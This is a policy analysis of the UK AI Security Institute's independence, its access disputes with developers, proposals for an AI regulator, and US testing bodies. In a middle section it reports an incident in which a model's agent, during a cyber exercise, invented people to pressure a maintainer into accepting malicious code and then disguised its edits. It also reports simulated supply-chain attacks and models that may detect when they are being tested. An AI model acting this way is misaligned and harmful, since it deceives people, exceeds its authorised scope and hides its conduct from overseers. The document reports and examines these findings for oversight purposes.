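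On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards for approved partners only, and did not submit it to AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. American organisations similar to AISI did get access. In its announcement, Anthropic limited the model to organisations in the US and said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners abroad.

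OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, and AISI had tested it, so there was no complete stop at this stage, at least for OpenAI.

On 22 September Anthropic launched another model, Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched two more, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A senior official said that the models came from American companies and "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the story the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

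Anthropic appeared to be complying. It is less clear what OpenAI did. The company declined to comment. Kelly reported that AISI would not get to test either company's new models, but the evidence for this was the White House's request, not a statement from OpenAI.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. The interruption is usually said to have lasted 17 days, counted from Politico's story to the Telegraph's, but it lasted 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1. The reversal meant that American developers could give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration, as The Straits Times put it, but it did not require them to. A test in October of a model launched in September would also be too late to count as a pre-deployment test.

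### Pressure from Washington or from a company?

Who withheld the models and why matters to role conflict. If a developer withheld them in retaliation for a bad report, AISI would have a reason to soften its next report, but it would have no such reason if they were withheld at the White House's request.

The dates fit what one would expect if Anthropic had been retaliating against AISI, which leaves some room for suspicion. On 4 August AISI published a report on alarming behaviour by Mythos 5, and four weeks later Anthropic launched the next version without showing it to AISI. That same week OpenAI, whose model did much better in the same report, let AISI test Astra.

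Pressure from the US government is the better-supported explanation, because it accounts for all of the events, while retaliation accounts for only some. Washington's restrictions on Anthropic's models began in June, before the behaviour in the report occurred. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from foreign organisations in general, and the White House later described holding models back as its standing policy. Anthropic also kept working with AISI on the July incident that the report described, and published its own findings alongside AISI's in October.

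The episode showed that retaliation could be hard to detect in future. A developer that wanted to avoid a test could now say it was following Washington's wishes, and outsiders could not know whether it had asked for permission to share the model.

### Staff and the chair's Anthropic stake

AISI's staff come from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, including companies it tests. CEPA credits staff hired from Google DeepMind and other leading labs with helping AISI build trust with companies. AISI has few other places to find people who know how to attack an advanced model, but we would also expect companies to trust the institute if they were beginning to capture it.

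The prospect of returning to an AI company may matter more than having worked at one. AISI staff below senior leadership earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars to join. Some call the job a "tour of duty", which implies they expect it to be temporary. A tester who hopes to work at Anthropic next year might hesitate to embarrass the company.

This worry is probably exaggerated for testers. Developers hire people who are good at breaking models, so the best way for a tester to impress them is to find a flaw that nobody else found. The worry applies more to managers, who negotiate access and decide what to publish, because a future employer may value them for their good relations with the company. A waiting period before departing staff can join a developer would reduce the risk.

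Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up AISI, is now founding an AI start-up in San Francisco. He has moved into the industry, but not to a company whose models AISI tests. One case is weak evidence of how often people leave AISI for the developers, and a list of where leavers went would be more useful.

Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs AISI, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute, to avoid a conflict of interest. He called the sale "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and approaching $900 billion by May 2026.

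The sale meant that Hogarth, as chair, would not profit if Anthropic did well, though he presumably still knows people at the company. In the OECD's terms, it turned an actual conflict into an apparent one at most. It compares favourably with the ARIA chair's plan to keep both jobs.

### Evidence of bias in either direction

AISI would be unlikely to have published its *Incident Report* of 4 August 2026 if it were protecting its partners. Its staff had run a cyber-security exercise 122 times with seven models, asking each to break into a simulated network. In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

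In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the volunteer who maintained the project. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The volunteer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

AISI named both companies' models in the report. It also blamed itself for leaving the internet connection open, for not monitoring the exercise live, and for mistakes in some runs that made the task look impossible to complete legitimately. As a "trusted testing partner", it had been able to switch off the developers' filters against cyber-attacks. These details make Anthropic look better than the numbers alone do, but they were true, and omitting them would have been unfair to the company.

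Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October together with a second report from AISI, accepted the main facts and confirmed that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. The two organisations agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested. But they disagreed over why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Training may have improved, or newer models may be better at noticing when they are being tested. A developer would prefer the first explanation. An institute afraid of losing access could easily have avoided this argument by leaving the question to Anthropic.

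AISI published a second critical finding on 28 September, four days after Politico's story. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (planting malicious code in software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. In its system card at the start of the month, OpenAI had described Astra as better aligned than its predecessor and better at staying within its authorised scope. Both results could be correct, because the tests were different. Still, AISI had contradicted a partner's main claim about its newest model when the institute badly needed that partner's cooperation.

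These two reports are better evidence of independence than most of what AISI publishes, because no company benefits from a report that its model tried to deceive a volunteer. Many of AISI's other reports measure capabilities, such as how well a model can hack, and a developer may not mind a high score. When AISI confirmed in April 2026 that Mythos was an exceptionally strong hacker, it was giving a warning, but potential customers could also read it as praise.

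The evidence that AISI goes easy on its partners is weaker and mostly concerns what is missing from the public record. AISI selects which results to publish, so readers can't tell whether it holds back the worst ones. Both critical reports appeared after the companies had launched the models, too late to disrupt a release. AISI also tends to fix problems privately with the developer, which keeps some bad news from the public even if nobody intends to hide it. On the whole, the published findings count against the claim that AISI is lenient. Comparing its unpublished reports with the published ones would be a much stronger test.

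### Why developers also need AISI

One reply to worries about access is that the companies also depend on AISI. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but kept it from the public because it could find and exploit security flaws. A company that calls its own product too dangerous to release may be suspected of advertising. AISI was the only government body outside the US with access to the model, and security experts widely cited the findings it published six days later. These gave Anthropic independent confirmation that it could not have produced itself.

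AISI also offers companies expert help from its red team with their safeguards, and it can draw on secret national security information that they lack. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, calls third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem". The value of such testing gives developers a reason not to put too much pressure on AISI, because a favourable verdict is useful to them only if people believe that AISI could have given an unfavourable one.

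The argument is correct but incomplete, because developers have shown that they can manage without AISI. In 2024 three of the four major developers had not given AISI the pre-release access they had agreed to, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. Mythos 5.1 went on sale to its approved partners without a British test. Developers can also have their models evaluated elsewhere, such as by the US government or METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, while AISI has no comparable alternative to the developers.

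Cavanaugh and Camilleri therefore suggest that AISI do more work that doesn't depend on early access. For instance, it could help British AI testing companies become trusted suppliers and help set the standards they must meet when the government hires them. This would leave AISI less exposed to a refusal by a developer or Washington. It would also add a role conflict, because AISI would be promoting the British testing industry while helping decide which of its firms were good enough.

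## Advising government, and the proposal for a separate regulator

Ministers value AISI's advice because it draws on tests of models that few others have seen. AISI gets those models from companies that ministers may decide to regulate. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) described the institute in October as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder.

### Whom AISI advises, and what the public sees

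AISI writes and speaks to the Prime Minister. Ministers use its test results in statements to Parliament, and its directors give evidence to committees of MPs. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes how the committee questioned Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta on 13 October 2026, partly about how they work with AISI, and then heard from AISI an hour later. MPs could therefore compare the companies' accounts of the relationship with AISI's. But AISI's director would have found it awkward to criticise the government with the Cabinet Office's most senior official on the same panel.

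AISI also talks to regulators. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that it often speaks to Ofcom, the communications regulator, which enforces online safety law (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The public does not know what AISI passes on in these conversations.

AISI's work with defence and security bodies is its least visible. When ministers renamed AISI in February 2025, they said it would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and run a joint team with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI. Advice on how a model could help someone build a weapon has to stay secret, so outsiders can't check whether AISI softened it.

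Other governments may soon ask AISI for advice too. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered them AISI's expertise, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). AISI is also due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

The letter that AISI's two directors wrote to Burnham is the best public example of the institute's advice. They reported that companies now use AI to build their next models, and warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were "highly uncertain" about this. They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace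 human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The passage on safety techniques criticizes developers most strongly, who rely on those techniques and intend to build more capable systems, but it doesn't recommend a rule.

At least some of AISI's partners already accepted its message. According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham told MPs that some people in the AI labs had themselves said that intervention was needed, and that his announcement came from those conversations as well as from AISI. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the date on the letter. The letter is therefore weaker evidence of AISI's independence than it would be if the companies had all opposed its message.

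The letter is also weak evidence of AISI's independence from ministers. The directors dated it Sunday 29 November. On Monday Burnham quoted it in a prepared announcement of his plans for Britain's G20 presidency, and his office put it online about ten minutes after the press release. Officials had probably been expecting the letter, and may have asked for it to support the announcement. It is proper for a government to ask for written advice, but if AISI had argued that the Prime Minister's plans were inadequate, it would have had more trouble getting him to publicise the letter.

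The advice also became less cautious as it passed from AISI to the Prime Minister and then to the press. The directors said it was highly uncertain whether AI could build better AI without human involvement. Burnham added that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". A Reuters report in The Straits Times attributed those words to the letter, but in Byrne's transcript they are Burnham's own comment. Readers could check the wording only because the letter was public.

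AISI had a small stake in what it told Burnham. If current safety techniques are inadequate, the government has more reason to pay for research on better ones, and AISI runs the main public grant programme for that research. The directors are probably right that the techniques are inadequate, but a second opinion from an adviser with no grants to give out would have been useful.

### Advisers with more than one government post

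Jade Leung was formerly both AISI's technology chief and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. An adviser who helps to run the tests can explain them to the Prime Minister directly. But the Prime Minister had no separate adviser to question AISI's results, since Leung would have been judging the work of Leung's own institute.

The adviser's job also involved attracting investment. The Cabinet Office reported that, when Leung stepped back from both posts, Narayan credited Leung with helping to establish AI Growth Zones, where the government makes it easier to build data centres. Companies that train advanced models are likely customers for those data centres. There is no evidence that this affected a test, and Leung's present government posts both concern security. The government could get a second opinion by choosing the Prime Minister's next adviser from outside AISI.

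People who have advised the Prime Minister can also move to the companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, is the ARIA chair whose lobbying job with Anthropic prompted the complaint in the House of Commons letter. He presumably knows how ministers weigh technical advice, which is useful to a company that wants to influence them. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer who had served in the government that founded AISI praised the institute and cited Clifford as "an apolitical official".

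### Giving advice about companies AISI depends on

Suppose ministers ask AISI whether to make testing before release compulsory. Its staff know better than almost anyone how often companies give them too little time, and may believe it should be. But in the same month, their colleagues may be negotiating with those companies over access to the next model. That could lead them to recommend a milder rule than they believe is necessary, or to report only technical facts and leave the policy to others. The second option is safer for AISI, but ministers then lose the judgement of the people who know most about how voluntary testing works.

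AISI could also be biased in favour of compulsory access, which would make it more powerful. If AISI recommended it, developers could dismiss the recommendation as an attempt to expand its own role.

Burnham's November announcement added to AISI's potential conflicts. The Prime Minister's Office asked companies to work with AISI on the new standards, and offered them AISI's expertise for "independent evaluation of their AI models". AISI could therefore write standards with developers, test their models, and advise ministers on whether the standards work. Burnham also told MPs that independent experts might be embedded in the labs. These experts would see more than visiting testers do, but would work every day among the people they were checking.

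Confidential test results can create a conflict with regulators. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the human rights committee, asked Narayan which regulators could block an AI system if they found serious risks before its launch. His main example was a set of legal conditions on automated decision-making, and he said that most other regulation relies on checking compliance after release. AISI assesses models before release and helps developers reduce the risks it finds, but it lacks regulators' power to act on them, and regulators mostly learn about these risks late.

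What AISI may tell a regulator therefore matters a great deal. If AISI learned in confidence that an unreleased image generator's filters against child abuse material were easy to defeat, Ofcom would want to know before the launch, but the developer would prefer to fix the fault quietly. AISI would also have to decide which regulator to tell. At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities relating to AI and none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

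### Ten gaps, and who might fill them

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. Its report of 18 November 2026 listed ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The table shows each gap beside the closest thing AISI currently does.

| Gap identified by the committee | Nearest thing AISI does now |
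| --- | --- |
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | Advises ministers on risks |
| Statutory powers for access to models | Negotiates access with each developer |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Tests models by agreement |
| Controls on companies' internal use, training and containment of models | Attacks companies' monitoring systems to find weaknesses |
| Safety evidence before release | Reports flaws to the developer |
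| Mandatory incident reporting | Has reported its own incident voluntarily |
| Power to restrict or halt a release | Nothing |
| Safeguards for irreversible release, such as publishing a model for anyone to download | Research on safeguards |
| Liability and redress | Nothing |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Nothing |

AISI could do more about verification and safety evidence with its current staff. Halting a release is a different job, because someone has to decide how much risk the public should accept and defend that decision against a company's lawyers. Courts and employment law would have to handle redress and whistleblowers.

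In its summary, the committee comes close to arguing that these jobs should be separated. It says decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", and research institutions should inform them. The summary doesn't name a body to hold the new powers, but it calls for protecting the voluntary cooperation and the talent on which AISI's work has depended. Protecting them would be easier if a body other than AISI did the enforcing.

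As an example of the verification problem, Byrne, who chairs the committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on how the company uses AI. Some redaction may be justified, but under a voluntary arrangement the company has a large say in what the public can read. In early 2024, IBTimes UK reported a related concern from Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, that private companies were defining the frontier of AI themselves, with a potential conflict of interest.

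The committee also wants a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. This duty would affect AISI even if AISI gained no new powers. If a model hurt people after AISI had warned the developer of the flaw, a court might treat the warning as evidence against the developer. If AISI had found nothing, the developer would use that in its defence. Developers would therefore have more reason to be careful about what they show AISI and to argue over the wording of its reports.

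### The human rights committee's regulator, and the government's position

The clearest call for a separate regulator came two months earlier, in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee wants an AI bill that bans the most dangerous uses of AI, regulates others according to risk, and sets up a new regulator. It argues that many regulators deal with some AI harms but none coordinates the work, so people who are harmed may find nobody able to put it right. It also wants whoever is best able to prevent a harm to be responsible for it, because developers can currently pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

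AISI does not study most of the harms that concern this committee. The committee's examples include software that profiles prisoners and disproportionately affects ethnic minorities, and face recognition in public places without consent. Ministers removed bias from AISI's remit in 2025, and experts on cyber-attacks and biological weapons would not be an obvious choice to investigate bias. The Joint Committee on Human Rights treats the regulator and AISI under separate headings. The proposed regulator would also cover the whole AI supply chain, according to Woollacott, whereas AISI deals mainly with a handful of developers.

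The peer who praised AISI in the June debate wanted existing regulators, rather than a new one, to apply a common set of principles, balanced against their duties on growth and innovation. Existing regulators know their own industries, which matters because a hospital's diagnostic software raises different problems from a bank's lending software. But a regulator with a duty to promote growth already has conflicting roles. Separating a new AI regulator from AISI would remove one conflict, but Parliament could create another by giving that regulator the same duty.

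Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but no such law followed (Rough, 2026, *AI safety*). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers powers to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used these powers by mid-October. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

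Burnham's four principles of 30 November, which include rapid reporting of incidents and independent checks on how developers manage risk, overlap with the business committee's list. But he offered them as the basis for an international agreement, and the announcement did not say who would enforce them in Britain. The legislation in the announcement was a cyber security bill, which would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours.

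AISI's existence may have made it easier for ministers to put off legislation. When Chakrabarti pointed out that Britain has no system of prior approval for AI like the one for medicines, Narayan replied that AI was more like the internet and that AISI assesses models before release. AISI does assess models before release, but unlike a medicines regulator, it can't refuse approval. Developers benefit if ministers treat voluntary testing as a substitute for approval, even if AISI's staff never favour them.

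### Three designs for AISI

The Tony Blair Institute wants AISI to become a statutory body without regulatory powers. The campaign group ControlAI wants AISI to become the regulator. Parliament could also create a new regulator and keep AISI as its technical adviser. The table compares these designs on four questions, though some of the answers would depend on how Parliament wrote the law.

| | Statutory AISI without regulatory powers | AISI as the regulator | New regulator advised by AISI |
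| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays? | The state | The state, or developers through fees | The state for AISI; the state or fees for the regulator |
| Who can withhold access? | Developers, unless the law requires access | Developers only by breaking the law or staying out of Britain | Developers, unless the regulator can demand access for AISI |
| Who decides on a release? | The developer | AISI | The regulator, or the developer if the regulator does not object |
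| Who can publish? | AISI, if the law gives it that right | AISI, within legal limits on confidential information | Both, within the same limits |

The Tony Blair Institute's design would make AISI a statutory body without regulatory powers. The best argument for it is that it would protect AISI's advice from ministers while leaving its relations with companies much as they are. Ministers narrowed AISI's remit in 2025 and moved it to another department in 2026 without needing a vote in Parliament. If AISI were established in law, such changes would normally need a vote, and the law could also give it the right to publish its advice. Parliament would have to write AISI's duties broadly, though, because a list of AI risks could be out of date within a year. A minister would probably still appoint the head and set the budget, so AISI would still face some political pressure, though less than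 it does now.

Ministers have let a similar promise lapse before. The government set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018 to advise on data and AI. It said it would put the centre on an independent statutory footing, but never passed the law. The centre remained inside a government department, its advisory board ended in 2023, and ministers renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in 2024. AISI is much larger and better known, so it would be harder to wind down quietly. But it also began as a unit inside a department, and a promise of later independence would give it little assurance.

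The main argument for making AISI the regulator, as ControlAI proposes, is that few people know how to attack an advanced model, and two organisations would compete for them. The business committee warned that the government can't manage AI safety unless it assembles the right skills. A single organisation could also act on its findings at once. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra before AISI had finished testing it, AISI could only record that its tests were incomplete, whereas a regulator might have made the company wait.

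Giving AISI the power to decide whether products can go on sale would also make self-review a much more serious problem. AISI funds safety methods, advises developers on safeguards and tests the results, so it would be judging products that use methods and safeguards it had helped to develop. If a product later caused harm, AISI would have a reason to defend its earlier advice. It would probably have to hand the grant programme to another body and stop helping companies to improve products it was about to judge.

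If a new regulator took advice from AISI, AISI could report that a model is dangerous without having to weigh the danger against the model's economic benefits. The regulator would make that decision and be accountable for it. If it ignored a warning, there would be a record of who had known what. The regulator could also take advice from academics and other testers, and deal with discrimination and privacy, which AISI has neither the remit nor the staff to handle.

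A new regulator might have nobody able to question AISI's findings. It would then tend to approve whatever AISI approved, and would be separate mainly in name. To avoid this, it would need a small technical team of its own, paid enough to attract people from AI companies.

AISI has a stake in the choice between these designs because it would gain power if it became the regulator and could lose staff and influence to a new regulator. Ministers should ask its directors how each design would affect testing, but should get advice on the choice itself from people whose jobs don't depend on the outcome.

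### Would enforcement powers cost AISI the companies' trust?

The usual objection to giving AISI regulatory powers is that companies would stop confiding in it, and this has some merit. Developers now show AISI a good deal that no law requires them to share. If AISI could fine a company or block a release, the company's lawyers would advise it to hand over only what the law required. AISI's staff would also have fewer informal conversations in which engineers admit what worries them.

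But companies in other industries disclose a great deal to regulators they have reason to fear. Banks show their accounts to supervisors who can fine them, because the law requires it. Developers would still want to hear about flaws before criminals found them. Trust has not reliably given AISI access to models either. Some developers failed to provide access in its first year, and in autumn 2026 a request from the White House was enough to interrupt access.

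A British law would not have fully solved that problem. As the business committee notes, most leading developers are based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make access for AISI a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would put pressure on a reluctant company that wanted British customers. But a company facing conflicting demands from British law and the White House might launch later in Britain. The condition would put even less pressure on a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its model and has no British business to lose. Larger markets such as the EU have more leverage, and EU officials can already demand access to models and fine their developers.

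The business committee lists access to models and the power to halt a release as separate gaps. Parliament could fill them separately by giving AISI a legal right to test models and giving another body the power to halt their release. Much of the argument about trust does not distinguish the power to see a model from the power to punish its developer. Fear of punishment is a good reason not to make AISI the enforcer, but it only weakly justifies letting developers refuse a test.

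Developers would still worry that anything they told AISI would reach the regulator. The law could partly address this by requiring AISI to tell the regulator about serious dangers to the public, but to keep confidential any trade secrets and any flaws that the developer fixes before release. Aviation accident investigators work under a comparable arrangement, in which they look for causes and leave punishment to others. Companies would probably tell AISI somewhat less than they do now, but they could no longer respond to an unwelcome report by withholding their next model from AISI.

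## How the United States and the European Union divide the same roles

The United States and the European Union (EU) also test advanced AI models, support research and advise on risk, but they divide these roles differently from Britain. American testers, like AISI, need developers' consent, and other officials decide whether to restrict a model. One office in the EU both enforces the law on advanced models and supports AI research and innovation.

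### CAISI and NIST's tradition of measuring without regulating

The nearest American equivalent of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), though nearly everything written about it uses the earlier name.

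NIST has done measurement work since 1901 and leaves rulemaking to others. Its scientists calibrate instruments, compare products and write standards, which companies follow by choice or because a customer or another agency insists. For example, developers voluntarily submit face recognition software for testing, knowing that NIST will publish the results under their names. They continued to do so after NIST reported in 2019 that many of the programs wrongly matched Asian and Black faces far more often than white ones. NIST is now extending this work to AI models with a programme that will grade them on exclusive test data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026).

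An agency that only measures never has to defend a decision to approve a product, so it has less reason to play down a fault it finds later. The drawback is that nobody has to act on its findings.

### One centre for helping companies and assessing them

CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can join the tests, and some of the work can take place in classified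 facilities.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, also made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing, joint research and best practice on commercial AI. That role depends on companies staying in touch, which they may do less if CAISI tells officials that their newest models are dangerous, as a security assessor sometimes must. AISI faces the same tension between working with companies and testing their models, but Lutnick made serving the industry an explicit duty for CAISI.

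CAISI also tracks how American models compare with foreign ones, a job AISI mostly lacks. It has published research on serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Senator Ted Budd praised this work as a way to steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese products, in a letter reproduced in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). A centre that serves American companies and also grades their Chinese competitors has a reason to be harder on the competitors. The findings may well be right, but readers could rule out such bias only if CAISI published comparable tests of American and Chinese models.

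CAISI had a budget of about $15 million in 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest was half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. AISI has almost six times as much. None of CAISI's budget comes from companies, so developers have leverage over it only through access to their models.

Some people who want CAISI to grow would let companies help pay for it. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, estimates that a much larger centre would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Congress would provide most of the money, but a NIST foundation could make up a shortfall, and partnerships with technology companies could cover some of the costs. The enlarged centre would test models, fund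 alignment research and advise the president. This combination of roles is very close to that of AISI, which also receives company contributions. Evaluation, research and emergency response would each have their own directorate, but the same leaders would coordinate all three, so the division would be a weak firewall at most.

### The NSA, the White House and the end of public reports

Politicians have interfered with CAISI more visibly than companies have. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns took charge, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. Burns's past job raised an ordinary conflict of interest, but recusal from tests of Anthropic's models would have resolved most of it. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next director, Chris Fall,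 resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director stepped in. In November CAISI still had no permanent head (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026), and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

In June President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the leading role in assessing cyber risks to the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and helps protect government networks. The NSA's director uses a classified test to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise licensing or compulsory approval, and NIST has only a consulting role.

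One objection is that the NSA helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it. This is a self-review problem even though no company is involved, and it is harder to detect because the test is classified. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that nobody outside the agencies can catch their mistakes. Liu would bring in research centres that work under long-term government contracts and take no money from developers.

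The same month, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Budd, a Republican, asked the officials to let CAISI publish again. The administration finished designing its voluntary cyber tests in early August but did not immediately explain how it would report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later reported that the administration had not published the framework for the tests either. In November, three months after the order's deadlines for the tests, CAISI was still not publishing.

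Some secrecy is reasonable, but AISI published critical reports on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during the same months, so a complete stop was probably unnecessary. The stop also removed the best evidence of whether CAISI's duty to industry affects its tests. Transformer noticed that Anthropic's and OpenAI's own safety reports on several 2026 models listed flaws found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may be finding fewer flaws or reporting them only to the government.

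In June the administration showed that it can restrict models without a licensing law by using export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, formally made the decision, but Transformer describes a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, and its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, but the tests had little effect on the outcome. The testers were separate from the people who decided, as British MPs recommend, but nobody had to consider the testers' evidence or explain setting it aside.

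### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The Accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It has four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and outside audits, and scrutiny by company boards (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). The companies later agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with standards for internal controls and board reviews to follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

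The Accord therefore adds a new kind of tester, an auditor that the developer chooses and presumably pays. It gives no official the power to stop a release if the auditor finds something alarming. At the signing, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). However, the White House was considering making the commitments binding.

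Avani Desai, who runs the security assessment firm Schellman, asked who would audit the auditors (Desai, *Schellman CEO*, 2026). Schellman sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited. Her question is still a good one, because a company free to choose any auditor can choose a lenient one.

Two proposals in Congress, both involving Republican Representative Jay Obernolte, would change CAISI's position. His AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee advanced in June 2026, would establish CAISI in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would also raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and commission a study on moving it out of NIST. CAISI would do much the same work as now, but a hostile administration would find it harder to abolish.

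The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte drafted with the Democrat Lori Trahan, goes further. Under the draft, CAISI would leave NIST but stay in the Commerce Department, with a budget of up to $100 million. It would license private organisations to audit models. Developers would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. This would answer part of Desai's question, since an auditor that passed everything could lose its licence. It would also give CAISI a new conflict, because it would license auditors who might contradict its own tests.

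Neither proposal would let CAISI block a model because it failed a test. A separate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would require some models to be evaluated before release (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Some members of the science committee have considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, State or War. They worry that the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety testing. The Department of Energy has secure facilities and scientists who understand weapons, but it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so moving CAISI there could replace one conflict with another.

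### A standards body modelled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of tester in July 2026. His Frontier AI Standards Body would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing.

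In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy describe the plan and respond to it. Under the plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

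What has happened to CAISI strengthens the case for this design. A body that can charge companies doesn't depend on Congress for $15 million a year, and could pay enough to recruit people from AI companies. The White House would also find it harder to remove its director after four days. Compulsory testing would put Hassabis's own company under the same obligation as its competitors, so the plan isn't simply self-serving, although a large developer can withstand a month's delay more easily than a small one.

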